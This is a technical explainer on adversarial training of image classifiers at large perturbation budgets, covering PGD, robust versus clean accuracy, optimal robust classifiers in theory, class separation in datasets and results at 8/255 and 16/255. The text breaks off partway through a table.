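# Adversarial training with large perturbation budgets and the width of the regions it creates around data points

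## Adversarial training, the perturbation budget, and two meanings of a valley

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually an image classifier, to keep the same classification when an input is deliberately changed by a small amount. At each training step, an attack program searches for the most damaging change to each example within a fixed size limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). The network then learns from the altered example under the original label. Researchers usually keep the budget small enough that a person would not notice the change. A larger budget requires the network to give the same label across a wider neighbourhood of every training example.

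### Loss, decision regions and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values), computes one score per class, and picks the class with the highest score. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, until the average loss over the training examples is small.

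A decision region is a set of inputs that the model gives the same label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary for an image as the set of inputs where the score of the true class equals the highest score among the wrong classes. The loss only partly determines whether the label is right. If the loss is below about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the label must be right. Above that value, with ten classes, the label may be right or wrong.

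An adversarial example is an input that lies within a set distance of a correctly labelled one and gets a different label from the classifier. Ordinary training leaves such inputs next to almost every image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used ordinary training to fit a large network to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly, but only 3.5% when an attack could shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

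### Norms and units

Two ways of measuring the size of a perturbation are common. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single value in the image, however many values change. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a budget set in this norm limits the combined change across all values.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A max-norm budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every colour value at once by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8 levels gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. The usual Euclidean budget on the same images is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one value by half its range or every value by about 2.3 levels. A budget of 32/255 on CIFAR-10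 is therefore very large in the max norm but small in the Euclidean norm.

### The min-max objective and one step of PGD

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, y the correct label, L the loss and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change within the budget that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to choose weights that make this worst loss low on average. If training keeps the worst loss anywhere in the ball of radius ε around an image below 0.69, the whole ball lies inside the correct decision region. Minimizing the objective therefore directly promotes a wide region around each point, and ε sets the width.

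In two dimensions, a max-norm ball is a square. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the squares around them. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend more, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed more capacity to learn such a boundary.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

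new x = Π( x + α · sign of the slope of L at x )

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. Take a colour value of 120 in the original image, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. The attack may use any value from 112 to 128. It starts at a random point in that range, say 127. If raising this value would raise the loss, the step moves it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the loss slopes the other way, the value goes to 125. Only the sign of the slope matters, so a value with a faint influence on the loss moves as far as one with a strong influence, and all 3,072 values move in the same step. The attack then recomputes the slopes at the new image and repeats.

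After the last step, the trainer treats the attacked image as an ordinary training image and updates the weights on it. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Typical neural networks don't meet either condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the highest loss that gradient-based methods can find. As they acknowledge, there could still be isolated points with higher loss that these methods don't find.

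The training procedure has changed little. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also uses 10 steps, each of 2 levels, a quarter of its 8/255 budget. Many groups now replace the plain loss with TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images.

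### Which budgets are standard and which are large

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for comparing robust classifiers, fixes the budgets at 8/255 in the max norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in the max norm for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, the convention since Mądry and colleagues has been 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label.

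| Data | Standard max-norm budget | Large max-norm budgets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 16/255 and 32/255 (about 0.06 and 0.13) |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 and above |

The MNIST budget can be almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget because most pixels of a scanned digit are close to black or white. A network can undo a shift of 0.3 by rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme, and the first layer of the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did learn to apply thresholds to its pixels. This method doesn't work for photographs, so whether a budget is "large" depends on the dataset.

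Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, studied the budgets in the right-hand column, where adversarial training from random initial weights becomes difficult. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, distinguish budgets by how the attacked images look. They say that an attack at 8/255 is imperceptible, that at 16/255 some attacked images look unchanged while others look partly like another class, and that at 32/255 the change is obvious and often alters the label a person would give. They consider robustness at 32/255 irrelevant in practice.

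There is also a hard limit on the budget a classifier can withstand. On a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel lies within 0.5 of middle grey, so an attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing on that. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. The attack in that test must have failed to find this simple perturbation.

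Every experiment has a training budget and a test budget, and the two can differ. Addepalli and colleagues, for instance, trained networks at 8/255 and at 16/255 and attacked each of them at both sizes. If both budgets change together, we cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the network or from the difficulty of the test.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and margin

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every permitted perturbation of a stated size. The first CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack at a budget of 8/255. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy at the same budget, against a stronger set of attacks, in the 2025 conference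 paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

The margin of a data point is its distance to the nearest decision boundary in a stated norm, and can be set to zero if the point is misclassified. A network classifies a point correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε exactly when the point's margin exceeds ε, so robust accuracy at ε is the share of test points with margins greater than ε. Robust accuracy at a single ε therefore gives only one point on the distribution of margins. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 even if one has margins just above that value and the other has margins far above it.

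Neither quantity is easy to measure. Croce and colleagues point out that exact robust accuracy is in general intractable, so published figures nearly always come from attacks. A successful attack proves that a misclassified input lies within the budget, but a failed one doesn't rule this out, since a better attack might succeed. Each attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound that overstates the network's robustness. On the same network, Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 56.1% with a single gradient step, 50.0% with 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% with 20. Estimates of the margin also tend to be too high, because the nearest adversarial example an attack finds may not be the nearest one that exists.

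Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 published networks and found that 13 had robust accuracy more than ten points below the original claim. For a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang, it fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. One common cause is gradient masking, in which a distorted loss surface makes gradient attacks fail even though misclassified inputs lie nearby. For example, a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues produced scores so large that the probability of the correct class rounded to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounded to zero, which left PGD with no direction to follow. The network's robust accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under the full set of attacks. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective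 without changing any of the network's answers. When the gradient vanishes in this way, the loss can look flat close to an image even though the decision boundary passes through the perturbation ball, so local flatness is poor evidence that the region around the image is wide.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a remedy. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings, two of them versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and counts a point as robust only if all four fail. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the four, which recolors randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that lowers the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. It needs only the class scores, so gradient masking does not affect it. AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*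 (2026). However, Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposed a classifier with an abrupt internal switch that disrupts gradient attacks, and had to run AutoAttack on several smoother stand-ins to get a fair test. For networks that rely on adversarial training alone, accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack usually differ only modestly. Bartoldson and colleagues found accuracy about one percentage point higher under a 40-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack.

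### Input valleys and flat minima

The loss L(θ, x, y) defines one surface when the weights θ vary and the input x is fixed, and another when x varies and θ is fixed. People, including Yu and colleagues, speak of a "wide valley" on both.

A data point's input valley is the region around it in which, with the weights held fixed, the loss stays low and the predicted label does not change. The margin limits how far the valley can extend toward the nearest decision boundary, but the valley may end sooner because the loss can rise well before the label changes. Some data points have much wider input valleys than others.

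The second kind of valley appears when the data are fixed and the weights vary. The loss, averaged over the data, then forms one surface for the whole network, with an axis for each weight, often many millions of them. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights around which this loss changes little. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is how fast the loss rises there. Researchers study flat minima for a different purpose, to explain why some networks do better than others on new, unattacked data.

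A model with a single weight shows why the two meanings of "valley" are easy to confuse. Its score is w·x, and it answers "positive" when the score is above zero. A positive example at x = 2 with weight w = 3 has a score of 6. Lowering the input by 0.5 changes the score to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and lowering the weight by 0.75 instead changes it to 2.25 × 2 = 4.5. The loss depends only on the score, so nobody could tell from the loss alone whether the input or the weight had changed. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) make the same observation about a linear layer inside a network, where perturbing the input adds Wδ to the output Wx and perturbing the weights adds δx. They infer that training against one kind of perturbation should give some protection against the other.

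In the same model, with one weight and one data point, the tolerance to weight changes can also vary greatly while the margin stays the same. When w = 3, the answer at x = 2 flips once the input has moved by 2 or the weight has moved by 3. If w is 0.3 instead, every input keeps its old answer and the boundary is still at zero, so the margin is still 2, but moving the weight by 0.3 is now enough to flip the answer.

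Zhang and colleagues tested how much a flat minimum in the weights protects real networks against changes to the input. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which has the same min-max form as adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the images. At a Euclidean budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual 0.5, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.4% after ordinary training and 25.4% after SAM. Adversarial training gave 52.4% with max-norm attacks in training and 57.5% with Euclidean ones, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 58.3% and 64.2% respectively, against 78.7% for SAM. Flattening the minimum did widen the valleys around inputs, but it gave less than half the robustness gain of adversarial training, even at this small budget. It does not follow that widening the input valleys flattens the minimum, and a larger budget might widen the valleys while sharpening the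 minimum.

The min-max objective also does not determine by itself how a larger budget changes the input valleys. Training minimises the average worst-case loss, so a network can lower it partly by becoming robust on easy examples while failing on hard ones. The optimiser may also fail to find good weights. Where balls around examples of different classes overlap, no classifier can be correct throughout both. The training loss is also computed on the training examples, whereas robust accuracy concerns new ones. Does a larger budget widen the input valley, for which points, and what does it make worse?

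## What theory says the best robust classifier looks like as the budget grows

Suppose we know exactly how often each class produces each input. The best robust classifier is then the one with the lowest robust error, the share of inputs that it gets wrong either as they are or after some permitted perturbation. At a budget of zero, this is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input the class most likely to have produced it. With a positive budget, the label at one point also affects whether attacks on its neighbours succeed, so we can't find the best classifier by choosing each point's label separately. This idealised problem leaves out scarce data and failed optimisation, which often keep real training runs from reaching the best classifier. Any movement of the boundary as the budget grows must therefore come from the data distribution and the budget.

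### Two classes of equal size

Take two classes of equal size, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, and call the distance between their centres D. The Bayes boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε does best to move each point straight towards that surface, which has the same effect as shifting both clouds towards it by ε. The halfway surface stays where it was. Shaeiri and colleagues proved that it minimises robust error whatever the budget, on the assumption that the best boundary is continuous, and that the robust error is

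Φ( (2ε − D) / (2σ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. With D = 4σ, the robust error is 2.3% at a budget of zero, 15.9% at σ and 50% at 2σ. At 2σ the attacker can carry a point from either centre to the boundary, and guessing does just as well.

Throughout this range, the boundary, the clean accuracy of 97.7% and the margin of every point stay the same, so a larger budget does not widen the region around any data point. Robust accuracy falls only because the test allows larger perturbations.

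This result depends on the norm. In the max norm, an attacker can shift every feature by ε at once, so a feature that differs only slightly between the two classes can become useless. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) derived the best robust classifier for this case in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the classifier weights each feature by its class average after moving that average towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. In one example, three features have class averages of ±1.5, ±2 and ±4 and a variance of 3. The Bayes classifier weights them 1.5 : 2 : 4. At a budget of 1.5 the weights become 0 : 0.5 : 2.5, and at a budget of 3 only the last feature has any weight. These changes tilt the boundary and, with equally likely classes, raise the clean error from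 0.32% to 0.64% and then to 1.05%.

The tilt disappears only if every useful feature separates the classes by the same amount, which is unlikely in real data. For small budgets, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that the extra clean error is at most of order ε², so halving the budget cuts this bound to about a quarter. They note that practical training rarely gets this close to the Bayes classifier's clean accuracy.

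### Unequal classes

Now put 90% of the data in one class. In one dimension, let the common class have its centre at −2 and the rare class at +2, both with standard deviation 1. The classifier answers "common" to the left of a threshold c and "rare" to the right. An attack succeeds on common points to the right of c − ε and on rare points to the left of c + ε, so the robust error is

0.9 · P(common point > c − ε) + 0.1 · P(rare point < c + ε)

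Moving the threshold slightly to the right saves the common points at c − ε and gives up the rare points at c + ε. At the best threshold the gain and the loss are equal:

0.9 · φ(c − ε + 2) = 0.1 · φ(c + ε − 2)

Here φ is the Gaussian density, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2). Dividing both sides by 0.1 and taking logarithms gives ln 9 = 2c(2 − ε), and therefore

c = ln 9 / (2(2 − ε))

| Budget | Best threshold | Clean error, rare class | Clean error, all data | Robust error | Robust error if the threshold stays at 0.55 |
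|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 7.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 18.4% | 1.9% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| 1.5 | 2.20 | 57.8% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 18.4% |

Most of the change does not show up in the overall clean error. At a budget of 1.5, the classifier still labels 94.2% of unattacked points correctly, but it mislabels more than half of the rare class. The distance from the common class's centre to the boundary has grown from 2.55 to 4.20, while the rare class's centre, which had a margin of 1.45, is now on the wrong side. The larger budget has widened the input valleys of the common class and narrowed those of the rare one.

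Moving the threshold is right by the standard of robust error, since leaving it at 0.55 would nearly double the error. But a classifier that always answered "common" would have a robust error of 10%, so by this point the best classifier almost ignores the rare class. As the budget approaches 2, the threshold goes to infinity and the rare class's region disappears.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, solved this problem for any number of dimensions and any class sizes. With centres at +μ and −μ, a standard deviation of 1 and a Euclidean budget ε smaller than the length of μ, the best robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for the same problem with both centres multiplied by 1 − ε/‖μ‖. Setting ‖μ‖ = 2 and a nine-to-one split gives exactly the thresholds in the table. Increasing the budget moves the threshold as a larger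 class imbalance would. At a budget of 1, the threshold matches that of an ordinary classifier for data with 81 common points for every rare one, and at 1.5 the equivalent ratio is 6,561 to 1. In the paper's plotted example, the centres are at −1 and +1, the rare class has 20% of the data and the budget is 0.5. The formula moves the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39, past the rare class's centre.

A more flexible classifier, such as a deep network with a curved boundary, could not avoid this trade-off. Dobriban and colleagues proved that for any classifier on these data, some linear classifier has no more clean error and no more robust error. The proof relies on the known fact that, among all regions containing a given share of a Gaussian cloud, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) gains the least probability when it grows by ε in every direction. The region where a classifier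 errs on one class grows this way under attack, so replacing it with a half-space of equal probability cannot raise the robust error on that class. The same holds for the other class. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, then shows that a single flat boundary can do at least as well as the two half-spaces. Dobriban and colleagues also showed that, in one dimension, a classifier whose regions are unions of intervals can come close to the best robust error only if it is close to a single threshold.

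Class imbalance normally makes classification easier, because guessing the common class is more often right. In the example above, the Bayes error is 2.3% with equal classes and 1.2% with a nine-to-one split. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that with a large budget, imbalance can instead increase the clean error of the best robust classifier. In the one-dimensional example, this reversal begins at a budget of 1, which is half the distance from each centre to the midpoint. At a budget of 1.5, the best robust classifier has a clean error of 2.3% with equal classes and 5.8% with a nine-to-one split.

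### When a decision region disappears

With three classes, a region can vanish suddenly. Dobriban and colleagues placed three Gaussian classes in a row, with 35% of the data in each outer class and 30% in the middle one. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. If that interval is no wider than 2ε, an attacker can push any point in it out of it. Every middle-class point is then vulnerable, and so are outer-class points inside the interval or near its ends, so removing the interval lowers the robust error. The best two-threshold classifier therefore has either no middle region or one wider than 2ε, and a tiny change in the class sizes can make it jump between the two.

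Two classes are enough for the same effect if one surrounds the other. Let one class fill a disc of radius R, let the other fill the plane around it, and give both the same uniform density. The Bayes boundary is the circle of radius R, with no clean errors at all. Now consider a classifier whose boundary is a circle of radius r with the same centre. An attacker can defeat it on inner-class points further than r − ε from the centre and on outer-class points nearer than r + ε. As long as r is at least ε and within ε of R, these points fill the ring between the radii r − ε and r + ε, which has area

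π(r + ε)² − π(r − ε)² = 4πrε

A smaller r makes this area smaller, so the circle should shrink. Once r reaches R − ε, no outer-class point is vulnerable, and shrinking further would only give up more of the inner class. The best disc therefore has radius R − ε.

With a budget of R/4, for example, the best radius is 3R/4. The vulnerable or mislabelled points then cover an area equal to 75% of the original disc, compared with 100% if the boundary had stayed at R. Only the outer class benefits, with its robust error falling to zero. The inner class's clean accuracy drops from 100% to 56%, and its robust accuracy drops from 56% to 25%.

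When the budget ε reaches R/2, the best radius, R − ε, equals the budget. An attacker can then push even the central point over the boundary, so a classifier that never predicts the inner class does equally well. Beyond R/2, a disc large enough to protect its centre would expose so many outer-class points that removing the disc is at least as good as any alternative, and the best radius jumps from R/2 to zero.

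The circle shrinks because it is curved, which makes the strip just outside it longer than the strip of equal width just inside, so the outer strip contains more points. On a straight boundary between equal densities, the two strips would contain equally many points, and there would be no reason to move the boundary. The effect is stronger in higher dimensions. For a ball in d dimensions, the best radius is still R − ε, but the clean accuracy on the inner class is (1 − ε/R)^d. In 100 dimensions, a budget of 1% of the radius reduces this accuracy to 37%.

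### Robust error as clean error plus a boundary penalty

A general identity lies behind all these cases. A point counts towards the robust error if the classifier mislabels it, or if the classifier labels it correctly but the boundary is less than ε away. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, wrote this as

robust error = clean error + ε · Per(ε)

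where ε · Per(ε) is the share of the data that the classifier gets right but that lies within ε of the boundary. They call Per(ε) a nonlocal perimeter. For a small budget, the data in a thin strip along the boundary amount to roughly the strip's width times its length times the density of the data there, so Per(ε) is close to the length of the boundary with each stretch weighted by density. The identity is exact for every two-class classifier and every budget, and it holds for any way of measuring distance.

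A classifier can lower the penalty by moving its boundary to where data are sparse, shortening it, or removing it. The threshold between the unequal Gaussians moved towards the smaller class, where it exposed fewer points. The circle shrank and then disappeared. In the disc example with R = 1 and a budget of 0.25, moving the boundary from the Bayes position to the best one raises the area of clean error from zero to 0.44π but lowers the penalty from π to 0.31π.

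Bungert and colleagues also proved that, for every positive Euclidean budget, at least one of the best robust classifiers has a smooth boundary, even if the Bayes boundary is jagged or the data are a finite set of points. Bungert and Stinson, in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022), studied what happens as the budget shrinks to zero. If there is a gap between the classes, many boundaries have the same clean error, so the ordinary training objective does not favor any one of them. Adversarial training with a very small budget selects the one with the smallest weighted perimeter.

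### How far the boundary can move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the best robust boundary with the Bayes boundary and bounded the largest distance between them. The intuition behind their proof comes from a balance that must hold at each point of a smooth optimal boundary. In two dimensions, if the boundary bends there like a circle of radius r around the inside class, the condition is

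(1 − ε/r) · inside-class density at depth ε inside = (1 + ε/r) · outside-class density at distance ε outside

The factors in brackets account for the different lengths of the two strips. For a flat boundary, r is infinite and both factors are 1, so the condition becomes the equation that gave the threshold between the unequal Gaussians. In the disc example, the two densities are equal but the factors differ, so the two sides of the condition cannot be equal while both classes have points within the perturbation budget of the circle. The circle therefore shrinks until the outer class has no points within that distance.

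Morris and colleagues proved that the distance between the robust and Bayes boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. They used two simplified calculations to show why these rates are probably the best possible. In one, the Bayes region is a disc of radius 1, and the two classes become equally likely as one approaches its edge. Shrinking the disc's radius by a small distance s adds about πs² to the clean error and reduces the perimeter penalty by 2πsε, so the best s is about ε.

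In the other, the Bayes region has a right-angled corner. Rounding the corner with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by about 0.43r, which reduces the penalty by an amount of order εr. The rounding mislabels an area of order r², but the classes are almost equally likely that close to the Bayes boundary, so the extra clean error is only of order r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε. For a budget of 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, so a corner can move inward by on the order of a hundred times the budget.

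Earlier constructions showed that high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy can be incompatible for linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues show that a classifier free to take any shape gives up only a limited amount of geometric accuracy, and their rates do not depend on the number of dimensions, d. A previous bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d + 2)). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that bound is close to 1 at any realistic budget and is therefore uninformative.

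The new theorem is much less informative for large budgets, however. Its constants still grow with the dimension, and its main argument works only for budgets below a limit that shrinks as the dimension rises. Above that limit, the proof makes the constant so large that the bound covers the whole region under study. The theorem also assumes that the advantage of the more likely class grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

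A version of the theorem holds for finite data when the number of samples is at least of order ε to the power −1.5d. For CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, that number has almost 7,000 digits. Fewer samples may well be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for datasets of the size people use.

### Black-and-white pixels and the limit for MNIST

Data made of extreme values behave very differently from Gaussian data. Shaeiri and colleagues studied a model in which each of two classes has a prototype image, with every pixel set to either −1 or +1. An image of a class is a copy of its prototype in which each pixel flips independently with the same probability, which is below one half. The Bayes classifier picks the class whose prototype differs from the image in fewer pixels.

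An attacker with a max-norm budget below 1 cannot change the sign of any pixel. The best robust classifier therefore replaces each pixel with its sign, which undoes the attack, and then counts as before. Its robust error equals the Bayes error at every budget below 1. At a budget of 1, the attacker can set every pixel to zero, and the error rises to 50%. For example, if the prototypes differ in 11 pixels and each pixel keeps its value 80% of the time, the robust error is 1.2% until the budget reaches 1. In this setting, every input valley can be very wide without reducing clean accuracy.

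When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.5, the budget at which an attacker can turn any image grey. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so the model suggests that a good MNIST classifier could withstand budgets not far below 0.5. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network for a budget of 0.4, and it kept about 90% accuracy under attacks of that size. A network trained for 0.5 seemed to reach 80%, but a stronger attack cut this to between 14% and 20%. The true robust accuracy must be lower still, because no classifier can beat guessing at this budget, and guessing is right for only about a tenth of the images.

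The Gaussian and black-and-white models are unusual because their best robust classifier can be written down. Shaeiri and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every distribution, even when the distribution is fully known. When many points with different labels are close together, protecting one means leaving some of its neighbours unprotected. Their proof shows that choosing which points to protect is as hard as a known problem about selecting well-separated nodes in a network.

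### How far apart differently labelled images are

A larger budget forces errors on a given set of images only if balls of that radius around differently labelled images overlap. Bungert and colleagues give a minimal example in which half of the data is at −1 and the other half, with a different label, is at +1. Once the budget exceeds 1, which is half the distance between the points, an attack can move either point to the midpoint. Any label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for at least one of the two points, so the robust error is at least 50%.

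Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between differently labelled images in real datasets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest max-norm distance between two training images with different labels is 0.212, or about 54 of the 255 colour levels. Between a test image and a differently labelled training image, it is 0.220, or about 56 levels. Two balls with a radius of 16 levels overlap only if their centres are less than 32 levels apart. So at a budget of 16/255, the balls around these differently labelled images do not overlap, and the closest two are about 22 levels apart. The closest pair starts to overlap at a budget of about 27/255, so at least one pair overlaps at 32/255.

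*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a second set of measurements, using 10,000 images from each of several datasets after removing duplicates and corrupted images. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.27, or about 69 levels, so none of those images have overlapping balls even at 32/255. The two results are compatible because comparing more images can reduce the smallest distance but cannot increase it. They also suggest that few pairs overlap at 32/255.

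| Data | Smallest max-norm distance between classes | Budget at which balls start to overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | *How to compare adversarial robustness* |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 0.18 | *How to compare adversarial robustness* |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | 0.27 | about 34/255 | *How to compare adversarial robustness* |
| CIFAR-10, training set | 0.212 | about 27/255 | Yang and colleagues |
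| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | about 12/255 | Yang and colleagues |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | about 9/255 | *How to compare adversarial robustness* |

A classifier could therefore achieve perfect robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 16/255, but not on SVHN or the traffic signs. The SVHN figure would be even lower if Yang and colleagues had not first removed three examples.

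From this separation, Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on the benchmark datasets. For example, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset, measured in the max norm. If differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart, an input within ε of one image is further than ε from every image with another label, so no attack within the budget succeeds. Their proof uses locally Lipschitz functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate near the data. They attribute the loss of accuracy in practice to training methods that fail to produce such functions or that generalise poorly to new images.

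This argument's weakness is that it covers only a finite collection of images. The nearest-image rule is perfectly robust on its stored images, but it may misclassify a new photograph whose nearest stored image belongs to a different class. The distances within one collection also don't rule out unseen images that fall between the classes.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) models the whole distribution of CIFAR-10 images with a generative network. Its bound implies that, for a quarter of the images, every classifier has adversarial perturbations no larger than a tenth of the image's norm. An average CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of about 30 when pixels run from 0 to 1, so a tenth of it is about 3, six times the standard Euclidean budget of 0.5. The bound therefore does not rule out robustness at standard budgets. It applies to real photographs only to the extent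 that the generative network's distribution resembles theirs.

Separation is also a poor guide to choosing the training budget. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on a two-dimensional dataset came at about twice the budget at which the classes meet, and on CIFAR-10 at less than a fifth of it. If only separation mattered, accuracy would start to fall once the budget passed that point. The paper's tentative explanation is that high robust accuracy is especially hard to train for in high dimensions.

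A perfectly robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of data distributions. In each distribution, the sign of a single coordinate gives the label, and a linear classifier that uses this coordinate classifies every clean test point correctly. The signs of some other coordinates also determine the label, through a rule that differs from one distribution to the next. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot flip those signs, so a classifier that used the rule would have 100% robust accuracy. But the training examples contain too little information about the rule, and every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the family.

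## Training runs at larger budgets: clean and robust accuracy

The theoretical results above mostly assume that the data distribution is known and that the optimiser finds the best classifier. Neither is true of real training runs. The balls of radius 16/255 around differently labelled CIFAR-10 images do not overlap, so the distances between images do not force any loss of accuracy at that budget. Yet when researchers doubled the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points, and some methods became less robust even to attacks of size 16/255.

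### The same method at 8/255 and at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues used four methods to train ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 at both budgets. They attacked every network at both budgets, so networks trained at different budgets can be compared on the same tests. Their main attack was GAMA, a gradient attack with 100 steps. They also used Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

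Plain PGD training, the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, trains the network only on attacked images. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops each attack early, once the network has misclassified the image a set number of times, and raises that number during training. TRADES penalises any change in the network's predictions under attack. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a step to TRADES, first shifting the weights in a direction that raises the loss and then training the shifted network to lower it.

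| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| Plain PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.2% | 25.1% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.7% | 22.9% | 29.5% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% | 18.9% |
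| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 15.9% | 24.2% |

With plain PGD training, the larger budget raised accuracy against 16/255 attacks by 11 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and accuracy against 8/255 attacks by about 2 points. FAT gained less against 16/255 attacks (8 points) but also lost less clean accuracy (9 points).

Because robust accuracy counts the images with margins above the attack size, the results for plain PGD training give a rough distribution of margins:

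| Margin of the test image | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
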